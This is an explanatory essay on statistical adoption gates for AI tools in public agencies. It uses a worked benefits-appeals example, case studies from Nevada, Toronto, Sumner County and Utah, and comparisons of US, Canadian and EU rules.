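If an agency can't count on its reviewers to catch a tool's mistakes, it has to test both the tool and the reviewers before anyone's income depends on them. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide from the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, sets out a way to decide whether to use AI. It consists mostly of questions for an agency to answer. Turning those questions into an adoption gate also takes some statistics.

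Suppose a benefits office decides 500 appeals a month from people whose benefits it has refused or cut. About 200 of these appeals should succeed. Each appeal takes an officer three hours, and people wait five months for an answer. The office wants an AI model to read each file and recommend whether to allow the appeal.

Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a system Nevada has built to analyse transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a decision to a human referee.

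### The task and the alternatives

The office first writes down what the tool will do, on which appeals and for whom. "Read the file and recommend an outcome to the officer who decides" is specific enough to test, unlike "speed up appeals".

It then lists ways to solve the problem without AI, including leaving things as they are. Suppose a third of the successful appeals succeed because of a letter that the office never asked for. Asking for it on the original claim form could prevent nearly 70 appeals a month, with no risk of a wrong AI recommendation.

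If AI still looks worthwhile, the office needs a shortlist of models. The City of Amsterdam has built a benchmark for this purpose, and *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare more than 30 models in Dutch. The benchmark covers factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data, along with two common office tasks, simplifying and summarising text. Honesty here means admitting when a question can't be answered, for instance because it rests on a false premise. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Honesty matters to an appeals office because a model that guesses when a document is missing is more dangerous than one that points out the gap.

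Samson and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and newer models may behave differently. Most of the tests have between 100 and 1,000 items, too few to separate models with similar scores. The summarising test uses translated news articles, which are much tidier than a benefits file. The researchers recommend using the benchmark only to shortlist models, then testing those models on the actual task.

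### The human baseline

To find out how often its officers are wrong, the office picks 500 past appeals at random. Two experienced readers each decide every appeal from the file, without seeing the original decision or each other's answer. A third settles their disagreements. At least one reader should come from outside the office, such as a tribunal judge or a welfare adviser, because colleagues who trained together may make the same mistakes.

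Suppose the readers find that 200 of the 500 appeals should have succeeded, and that officers refused 12 of those. The wrongful refusal rate is 6%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be between about 3% and 10%.

Some appeals have no agreed answer. Two readers may still disagree, after discussing a case, about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. The office should keep such cases in the test and score the tool twice, counting its answers to them first as right and then as wrong. If the tool passes both times, the disputed cases don't affect the result. If it passes only once, the office needs more cases or a clearer rule. If the readers disagree about a quarter of all appeals, the standard is unclear. Using the tool would then set a policy that nobody chose, so people should keep making those decisions until the office has clarified the standard.

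### Error limits by type of harm

A single accuracy target can hide the errors that matter most. According to an AI-written summary on Ground News, Nevada's contract with Google required a 90% success rate. If 40% of appeals should succeed, a tool could meet that target while recommending refusal for a quarter of the people who should win, as long as it made no other mistakes. Srinivasan and Laird describe a system that California used during the pandemic to look for fraudulent benefit claims. It led the state to invalidate 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate.

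The office therefore sets a separate limit for each kind of harm.

| Error | Main harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends refusing an appeal that should succeed | Someone loses income they are owed | Below 5% of such appeals |
| Recommends allowing an appeal that should fail | The public pays too much | Below 10% of such appeals |
| States a fact that isn't in the file | The officer is misled about the case | Below 1% of all appeals |

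These numbers are policy choices, and another office could reasonably choose others. Srinivasan and Laird leave the acceptable level of risk to each agency. But the office has to set its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score the tool got.

### How many cases a test needs

A tool that makes no mistakes in 20 cases may still make many in the next 1,000. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

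upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. To show a rate below 5%, the office needs 59 cases without an error, and for a rate below 1% it needs 299. If there are errors, it needs more cases. With two errors in 300 cases, the observed rate is 0.7%, but the upper limit is about 2.1%.

| To show an error rate below | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
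|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest possible test takes little work but rejects many good tools. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error. If the office uses 200 cases and allows up to four errors, the same tool has a 95% chance of passing, while a tool that is wrong 5% of the time has less than a 3% chance.

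Only appeals that should succeed can be wrongly refused, so the office must test about 500 appeals to get 200 that should succeed. The appeals should be a random sample and independent of one another, because the office learns little more from ten near-identical appeals prepared by one adviser than from one.

### A silent trial on local cases

In a silent trial, the tool runs on real appeals as they arrive, but the people deciding them don't see its output. Hospitals have used this method for several years. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery.

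The team measured the model by the chance that it would rank a kidney needing surgery above one that didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss. The model scored 0.90 on images held back from its original data. In a silent trial on new patients it scored 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off it flagged every kidney. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, but adjusting for age had hardly helped.

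Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where it scored 0.91. They needed the second trial because they had used the first to find and fix the fault, and a model can look good on cases its makers have already studied.

Similarly, a benefits office's tool may read typed documents well but fail on a photograph of a crumpled payslip, and the office won't discover this if the supplier chooses the test files. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a medical paper, also recommends locking the model before the silent trial, so that the hospital tests the version it will use.

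A silent trial isn't enough if nobody checks the tool's answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical performance measures, but far fewer reported checking the output against the correct answers for the hospital's own cases. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed.

In the example, the trial covers one month's appeals. Officers decide them as usual, and the independent readers then establish the right answers. Suppose the tool recommends refusing three of the 200 appeals that should succeed, while officers refuse 11. The upper limit on the tool's rate of wrongful refusals is about 3.8%, so it passes. The office owes money to the 11 people its officers wrongly refused, and it should reopen their cases at once. Hiding the tool's output from officers during the trial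 does not justify leaving known mistakes uncorrected.

### A sample for each important group

An average error rate can hide a higher rate in one group. If all three of the tool's errors were among 20 people whose evidence the office had translated, the error rate for that group would be 15%. Even with no errors on those 20 appeals, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be 14%, far above the 5% allowed.

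Kwong and colleagues checked their model by sex, ultrasound machine and postal area, which is more than many developers do. But for one postal area, the share of healthy kidneys that the model correctly cleared could have been from 24% to 89%. That range is too wide to show whether the model is safe there.

Each important group needs its own sample, and small samples are more of a problem when there are several groups. If the office tests five groups with 59 cases each and allows no errors, a tool that is wrong 1% of the time in every group will pass in all five only about 5% of the time. With 200 cases per group and up to four errors allowed in each, it will pass in all five about 77% of the time.

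The office should choose the groups in advance, picking those where it has reason to expect trouble, such as appeals with translated evidence, handwritten files or appellants without an adviser. If a group has too few new appeals, the office can add old ones from its archive or pool cases with neighbouring offices. Until the office has enough cases, officers should decide that group's appeals without a recommendation.

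### Officers working with the tool

The silent trial measures the tool alone, so the office also has to test how well officers decide when they see its recommendations. The test must give them only as much time as they will have in practice. Nevada's account of its appeals assistant, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of US states' chief information officers, describes the tool as designed to "empower, not replace" referees. But Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reports that a ruling is expected to take five minutes instead of three hours. A referee can't read a long transcript in five minutes, so a test that gave referees an hour would show little about Nevada's system.

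The most realistic test would show recommendations to officers in a random half of new appeals. However, to detect a fall in wrongful refusals from 6% to 3%, each half would need about 750 appeals that should succeed, or more than seven months' work. A workshop is quicker. In it, twenty officers each decide 40 old appeals, half of them with a recommendation, and each appeal goes to some officers with the recommendation and to others without it. The office deliberately includes many appeals on which the tool was wrong.

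It can then combine the results with the silent trial. Suppose officers follow 70% of the tool's wrong refusals, and refuse 1% of deserving appeals that the tool would allow. The tool is wrong on 1.5% of deserving appeals, so the officers' rate of wrongful refusal would be about

0.015 × 0.70 + 0.985 × 0.01 = 2%

That is a third of the present rate. Officers may concentrate harder in a workshop than on a busy workday, which is one reason to keep measuring after the launch.

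### A judge without a stake

The supplier, the manager who proposed the tool and anyone who has promised savings from it should not score the test. A state auditor or a university team could do it for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The scorer should hold the test cases and answers, and the supplier should never see either.

Srinivasan and Laird give the final decision to the agency's own senior staff, such as its lawyers and technology officers, which is reasonable because the agency answers for the decision. But those staff should receive a score they can't change, and publish their reasons if they launch a tool despite a failing score. Srinivasan and Laird also treat a supplier's refusal to answer questions as a red flag, even if the supplier says the answer is a trade secret.

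### Release in stages and a rule for stopping

The office starts by showing officers the tool's recommendations in one appeal in ten, chosen at random, then in half, and later in nine out of ten. The last tenth permanently goes without recommendations, to give the office a comparison group and keep officers in practice in case the tool has to be switched off.

Officers who saw only the recommendations to allow an appeal would soon learn that no recommendation means the tool's result points to refusal. Showing only those recommendations is therefore less safe than it might seem, even though a mistaken one costs nobody their income.

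At each stage, permission to use the tool should lapse unless the office renews it. Srinivasan and Laird call a decision to go ahead "proceed with AI for now". They have agencies repeat the decision after planning, after testing and during use, with the option of rolling the tool back. They also warn agencies not to keep a bad tool just because they have already paid for it.

A stopping rule makes that easier. Suppose the independent readers check 100 randomly chosen refused appeals a month, and the tests suggested that no more than two should be wrong. The office suspends the tool if the readers find seven or more wrong refusals. If the true error rate stays at 2%, the rule has about a 5% chance of causing a needless suspension in a year. If the error rate rises to 8%, the rule has a 70% chance of stopping the tool in the first month and a 91% chance within two months. The office should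 name the person who will switch the tool off without needing anyone's permission.

Few organisations have shown how well such rules work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of medical AI, found many calls for monitoring and for ways to retire models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do either.

### When the model changes

An updated model is a different tool, and its supplier may consider the change too small to mention. The contract should therefore require notice of every update and let the office keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

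A retest can be much faster than the first test. The office runs the new version on the 500 appeals whose answers it already knows. If the old and new versions disagree on 15 of them, it needs to examine only those 15. It should also add some recent appeals each time, because a supplier that retests on the same cases repeatedly can fit its model to them.

Other changes can matter as much as a new model. The Toronto model, for example, failed because of a file format. The office should therefore also retest when benefit law changes, when a different kind of claimant begins to appeal, and when it buys a new scanner.

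### Sumner County's pilot

The Sumner County school district in Tennessee set up a small adoption gate for the reading tool Coursemojo. It tried the tool in one classroom for five days, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms for a school year.

A five-day trial is long enough to learn whether pupils can log in, whether the tool fits the lesson and whether the teacher wants to continue. It is too short to show an effect on reading, and it can't establish that the tool's feedback is accurate. If a teacher checked one comment for each of 25 pupils and found no mistakes, up to 11% of the comments could still be wrong, or more if similar pupils got similar comments.

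The second stage was much more informative because it had a comparison group. *Coursemojo Efficacy Study* (Schechter, Gulemetova and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 pupils in six schools that used the tool with 1,186 pupils in six that didn't. After adjustment for earlier scores and pupils' backgrounds, pupils in the schools that used it scored 7.5 points higher on the state test. This difference of 0.12 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. *Coursemojo (Mojo)*, an outside rating by Evidence for ESSA, rates the evidence "moderate" and reports an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations across several tests.

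The district didn't choose the six schools at random, and about 40% of their pupils were economically disadvantaged, compared with 25% at the other schools. Statistical adjustment helps, but with only twelve schools, a few energetic head teachers could account for much of a difference this small. Pupils who used the tool at least two and a half days a week did best, and those who used it least did slightly worse than pupils without it. Frequent use may have helped, or better-organised teachers may have used the tool more.

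The study measured reading scores, not whether the tool judged pupils' answers correctly. For a reading aid that a teacher supervises, higher scores may be all a district needs to know. A district that wanted the tool to grade pupils would need a separate test.

Sumner's gate was weakest at the decision to expand. While the pilot was still running, the superintendent told K-12 Dive that the tool would be in more grades the following year. He had encouraging results from tests during the year, but the state results weren't due until the summer. The district then gave the tool to every middle school, which left none for comparison. Coursemojo's *Sumner County Schools Using AI Teaching Assistant Post Strong English Language Arts* (2026) reports that proficiency rose by 3.7 percentage points where pupils used the tool most and fell by 0.2 where they used it little or not at all. That difference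 could come from the tool or from well-run schools using it more. If the district had drawn lots to decide which schools got the tool first in the seventh and eighth grades, it would have better evidence now, for almost no extra money.

### Matching the gate to the pressures

A gate also has to withstand the pressures that lead agencies to skip tests.

| Pressure | Feature of the gate |
|---|---|
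| A free or very cheap offer | The possible harm determines the test, whatever the price |
| A wish to be seen as a leader | No launch date or announcement until the results are public |
| Other agencies have already adopted | The office asks them for test results, including failures, and publishes its own |
| A grant that is about to lapse | The funder lets the office reserve the money until the test ends |
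| A savings target | The budget counts no saving before the test with officers |

The last rule can make a large difference. The office decides 6,000 appeals a year, so cutting each from three hours to five minutes would save 17,500 hours. If the test shows that officers need two hours to decide well with the tool, the saving is only 6,000 hours. An office that had already cut staff based on the first figure would have to choose between a new backlog and rushed decisions.

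Nevada faced some of this pressure but still delayed launching its AI tool for unemployment appeals. The state had been testing the tool for a few months when it signed the contract in August 2024, and it expected to start using it within months (Fortune, 2024). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the launch was delayed because the tool's accuracy was disappointing. The state was only rolling it out in March 2026, at a total cost of $2.6 million (AP, 2026). A target written into the contract probably made it easier to wait.

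### Slowness, paperwork and bad human practice

People most often complain that gates are slow. The office in the example needs about four months, with one month each for the baseline and limits, the silent trial, the readers' answers and the workshop. If each reader spends an hour on an appeal, the readers need about 2,000 hours, roughly a ninth of the time officers spend on appeals in a year. That is a lot of work, and people are waiting for decisions in the meantime.

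If waiting does serious harm, the office can start the silent trial on the first day, since it affects nobody's appeal. In about nine days, the office will receive 59 appeals that should succeed. If the tool gets them all right, the office could begin a small supervised release while testing continues. A tool that only sorts the post needs just a quick check. Later tests are faster because the office already has its cases, answers and readers.

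A more serious danger is that the gate becomes paperwork. An agency can answer many of Srinivasan and Laird's questions, such as whether it has a chief AI officer, without learning how often its tool is wrong. In medicine, too, AI tools can be approved without evidence that they work. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

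Numerical limits and an outside scorer make it harder for a tool to pass on paperwork alone. Publishing how many tools the gate has rejected or sent back also helps. If all of the last 40 were approved, either the suppliers are unusually good or the tests are too weak.

The last objection is that a gate protects bad human practice. If the tool is graded against officers' own decisions, it will be marked wrong each time it corrects their mistakes, and any prejudice in those decisions will become part of the standard. The example therefore uses independent readers instead. When the tool and an officer disagree, the readers should see both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the tool.

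A gate can still favour the status quo if it tests only the new tool. In the example, the officers' rate of wrongful refusal was 6%, so they would have failed the 5% limit set for the tool. A tool with a rate of 5.5% would also fail, but rejecting it would send every appeal back to officers who do slightly worse. The office should then improve the tool or the officers' work, whichever is quicker, and test again. If the tool is clearly better than the officers but exceeds the limit, the office can reasonably use it for a fixed period under close monitoring, as long as it publishes both error rates.

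## Adoption gates in law and policy

Several governments require agencies to pass a gate before they use AI for consequential decisions. The US and Canadian gates are in force. The EU's is law, but its main duties don't apply yet.

| | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canada's directive | EU AI Act, high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI that is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Systems that assist or replace an official's judgement | Listed uses, including grading, judges' research and benefit eligibility |
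| Evidence before use | Testing and an impact assessment | A scored questionnaire, with peer review from level 2 | Tests against thresholds set in advance, with documentation |
| Who judges it | The agency | The department and its peer reviewers | Usually the supplier |
| Who may waive it | The agency's chief AI officer | The Treasury Board, as for its other policies | A national regulator, in exceptional cases |
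| On failure | The agency must stop using the AI | The Treasury Board decides what to do | The supplier must correct or withdraw the system, and may face a fine |

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires federal agencies both to adopt AI faster and to manage its risks. It does not bind courts, states or school districts, so it would not have covered MiDAS or San Diego's grading tool.

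The strictest duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud against government services and allocating care under public insurance. An agency can decide that its own tool is an exception, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

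Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the tool's purpose, data, costs, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and benefits compared with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal.

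Much of this resembles the gate the benefits office designed for its appeals tool. But the office set limits on errors before it saw any results, and OMB doesn't require agencies to do that. Agencies must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but they choose the level. If a tool wrongly refused 15% of the appeals that should succeed, an agency could record that figure, have an official accept the risk and use the tool.

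OMB also lets agencies describe a tool's benefits with "qualitative analysis", so they don't have to measure how often their staff are wrong. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may query the tool directly or send the supplier its test cases and get the results back. Querying directly is safer because sending the test cases shows them to the supplier, although OMB separately encourages agencies to check that suppliers haven't trained their models on test data.

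M-25-21 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two and finds that most of the safeguards remain. The new memorandum no longer requires agencies to notify people about the AI or let them opt out, and it exempts pilot programs from most of the rules.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, requires more scrutiny of systems that could do more harm. A department fills in a questionnaire, and the score places its system on one of four levels. Level 1 is for decisions whose effects are brief and reversible, and level 4 is for those whose effects are permanent. The questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The department must publish the result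 before it starts using the system.

Experts must also review systems at level 2 and above. The Government of Canada's *Guide on peer review* requires the department to publish the full review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. The government's draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, adds approval by a central review board at levels 2 and 3. Level 4 systems also need specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

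Publishing the review is an advantage over the US system because outsiders can see an expert's doubts while there is still time to act on them. The questionnaire is less useful as evidence because its score reflects how much harm a system could do and what precautions the department has taken. The error rate has to come from the department's own tests.

The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck*, part of a review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, proposed adding questions about why a department wanted to automate. Honest answers could reveal that a department was counting on savings before it had spent them. The document also proposed that departments finish peer reviews before launch and publish them, which suggests that the original rules had allowed some reviews to be finished too late to prevent problems.

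There is little evidence on how well departments comply. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) names several bodies that have completed assessments, including the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. But completed assessments can't show how many other systems should have been assessed and weren't.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes some in schools, courts and public agencies. In education, it covers AI that decides admissions, evaluates students' learning or watches for cheating during tests, so a detector that a university runs on coursework may fall outside it. In courts, it covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the facts and the law. In public benefits, it covers AI that authorities use to assess eligibility, or to grant, cut or reclaim payments.

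The supplier of such a system will have to manage its risks, check its training data, state its accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The supplier will also have to test the system against thresholds fixed in advance, a requirement closer to the appeals office's gate than anything in M-25-21. But the supplier sets those thresholds, doesn't have to test on the buyer's own cases, and for these uses certifies its own compliance. A public body will have to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and suspend its use if it seems dangerous.

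These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
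|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for education, courts and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that safety law already regulates | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems that reach the market before the new date get a further grace period. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave suppliers and public authorities until August 2030 to make these systems comply. A supplier that launches a benefits tool in November 2027 may therefore have years longer to comply than one that tests for another two months first. Data protection law, the basis of the SCHUFA ruling, applies in the meantime.

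### Utah's staged pilot for acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect, reviews each of the next 400 afterwards, and then checks only a weekly sample.

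In Utah, the default is the opposite of the one in M-25-21. Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe, so the AI needs special permission to do so. The state's AI office can't grant that permission unless the agency that regulates the profession also signs, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The formula from the previous section shows what a clean record would prove. In an earlier Utah pilot, listed in the table, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

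| Prescriptions without an error | Error rate could still be as high as | Chance that an AI with a 1% error rate gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 37% |
| 250 (Doctronic, per drug class) | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 0.7% |

A hundred clean cases are weak evidence for letting prescriptions go out unchecked. If the true error rate is 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients will get a wrong prescription before a physician looks at it. Five hundred clean cases are much better evidence, but a test of that size would still often miss a rare, serious mistake. An AI that makes one such mistake in every 1,000 prescriptions has a 61% chance of making none in 500. If only 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin, on which acne can look different, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is 5.8%.

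These figures also assume that the physician notices every error. If Utah's reviewer missed two-thirds of them, as the doctors checking AI-drafted replies did, finding no errors in 500 prescriptions would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.8%. The evidence would be stronger if the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The list limits how much harm a mistake can do, because it excludes pills such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It also makes the test more informative, because each treatment gets more cases. Doctronic's AI can renew nearly 200 medications, and 500 cases spread evenly across them would give fewer than three for each. But the list doesn't protect a patient whose rash isn't acne, or whose acne is a symptom of a condition that needs a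 doctor.

The stages work as a gate only if moving to the next one depends on the number of errors as well as the number of cases. Utah and the company need to agree in advance how many wrong prescriptions would keep the AI in its current stage or end the pilot.

The licensing agency can also approve a tool without the profession's agreement. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department describes these agreements as 12-month tests and says they do not endorse the technology.

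### Agencies classify their own tools

An adoption gate can't stop a tool that an agency never submits for review. In January 2026 the US Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the agency's public list of AI uses. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent".

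The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's own list supports that view, since it includes both loans and fraud detection. The managers may have thought that a flag only starts an investigation. But an accusation can itself do great harm, as people wrongly accused by MiDAS found. The agency has accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

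Other agencies dropped the high-impact label from some AI tools as the compliance deadline arrived. The Department of Energy had listed two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as high-impact, then reclassified both in April 2026, which exempted them from the rules. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Both agencies may have been right, because general assistants and records systems do not necessarily make decisions, but they also stood to avoid the work of complying.

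### Advisory tools fall outside the rules

OMB's phrase "principal basis" leaves out AI that contributes to an important decision without being a main reason for it. It could leave out AI that only writes summaries, even though a summary can determine a decision without recommending anything.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general chat tools that they may use with patients' information. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and found that 79 were clinical. The most common uses were drafting clinical notes and summarising patients' care. Yet the department did not class the tools as high-impact, and its leaders compared them to search engines, according to the review.

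The VA did class a purpose-built tool for drafting clinical notes as high-impact, which meant testing it before use. But doctors could get much the same draft from chat tools that didn't have to be tested. The VA also had no way to label notes written with AI, so it couldn't trace errors back to the chat tools. It has accepted a recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact.

The EU Act has a similar gap. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, and the supplier is the first to assess whether it qualifies. A supplier could argue that a tool for searching case files is merely preparatory, although a search that misses the builder's fifth email could change who wins. Canada's directive avoids much of this problem by covering systems that assist a decision, and Quebec's guidelines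 for judges do so by focusing on a tool's effect.

### Waivers and pilots

A US agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the required safeguards if complying would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same officer's job is to promote AI in the agency. The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and recertify it every year, but doesn't need OMB's permission.

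Agencies have hardly used their waiver power so far. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and described one waiver, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review, which is meant to catch what the developers missed. The tool wasn't classed as high-impact, so the waiver probably did little harm. Waivers may be rare because agencies can instead reclassify a tool, which removes every duty at once.

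The exemption for pilots may matter more. It has a good purpose, because agencies get evidence from limited trials. OMB requires these pilots to be of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer to certify them, but the memorandum doesn't define that phrase. An agency could call a tool a pilot while using it on thousands of people's claims. Agencies don't have to use the exemption, though. For example, U.S. Medicine listed testing and an impact assessment among the safeguards for the VA's note-drafting tool while the tool was still in a pilot.

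### Deadlines slip

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. When FedScoop checked that month, the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated lists and did not reply. Health and Human Services is responsible for Medicare's WISeR model.

A department whose list is missing may still have run its tests, and Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had known about broadly similar requirements since March 2024. Even NASA, which said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, had not completed the independent review.

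The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was even later. In September it told auditors that its impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using would be complete in November, seven months after the deadline. OMB's rule requires the agency to stop using such AI in the meantime, but Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, does not report that it stopped using any of it. MeriTalk reports that auditors found Department of Agriculture officials had put introducing AI ahead of security controls.

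The EU had a better reason for its 16-month delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the technical standards translating the Act into practical steps weren't ready. Without them, suppliers can't easily comply. But schools and agencies did not have to pause their use of AI in the meantime, so pupils and claimants bear the risk of the delay.

### Published assessments lack results

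A completed form may still omit the AI system's error rate. Auditors at the IRS examined the documents for five uses of AI and found that only one had any record of how staff had tested it. Managers said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to write the checks down. They may be right, but without records nobody else can verify the result or repeat the test when the model changes.

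Public lists of AI tools reveal even less. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Homeland Security's list contained the required information. But the entries include little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. The lists can also be incomplete. GAO identified AI tools that the IRS had left out of its list.

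This is partly a fault in the rules. The VA filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, but a field confirming that a test took place doesn't show how many errors the test found. OMB could require agencies to publish, for each tool, the number of cases tested, the number of each kind of error, and the same figures for staff working without the tool. This would take a few lines, and agencies that had run proper tests would already have the numbers.

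### Systems that a gate stopped

M-25-21 seems to have stopped some systems. The VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment; without those changes, it would have had 94 in use. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the standards, and NASA said it had removed its non-compliant uses. The State Department's list showed a retired high-impact pilot, although a spokesperson said the department hadn't decommissioned anything.

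These cases show that a deadline backed by a duty to stop can make agencies review the tools they use. They don't show that the gate led agencies to drop the unreliable ones, because FedScoop gives no test results for any of the tools. An agency may have dropped an accurate tool because the paperwork was too much trouble and kept a worse one whose forms were complete. Nevada's delay of its unemployment appeals tool is a clearer example of evidence holding back a launch, but a contract set the accuracy target there, not a law or policy.
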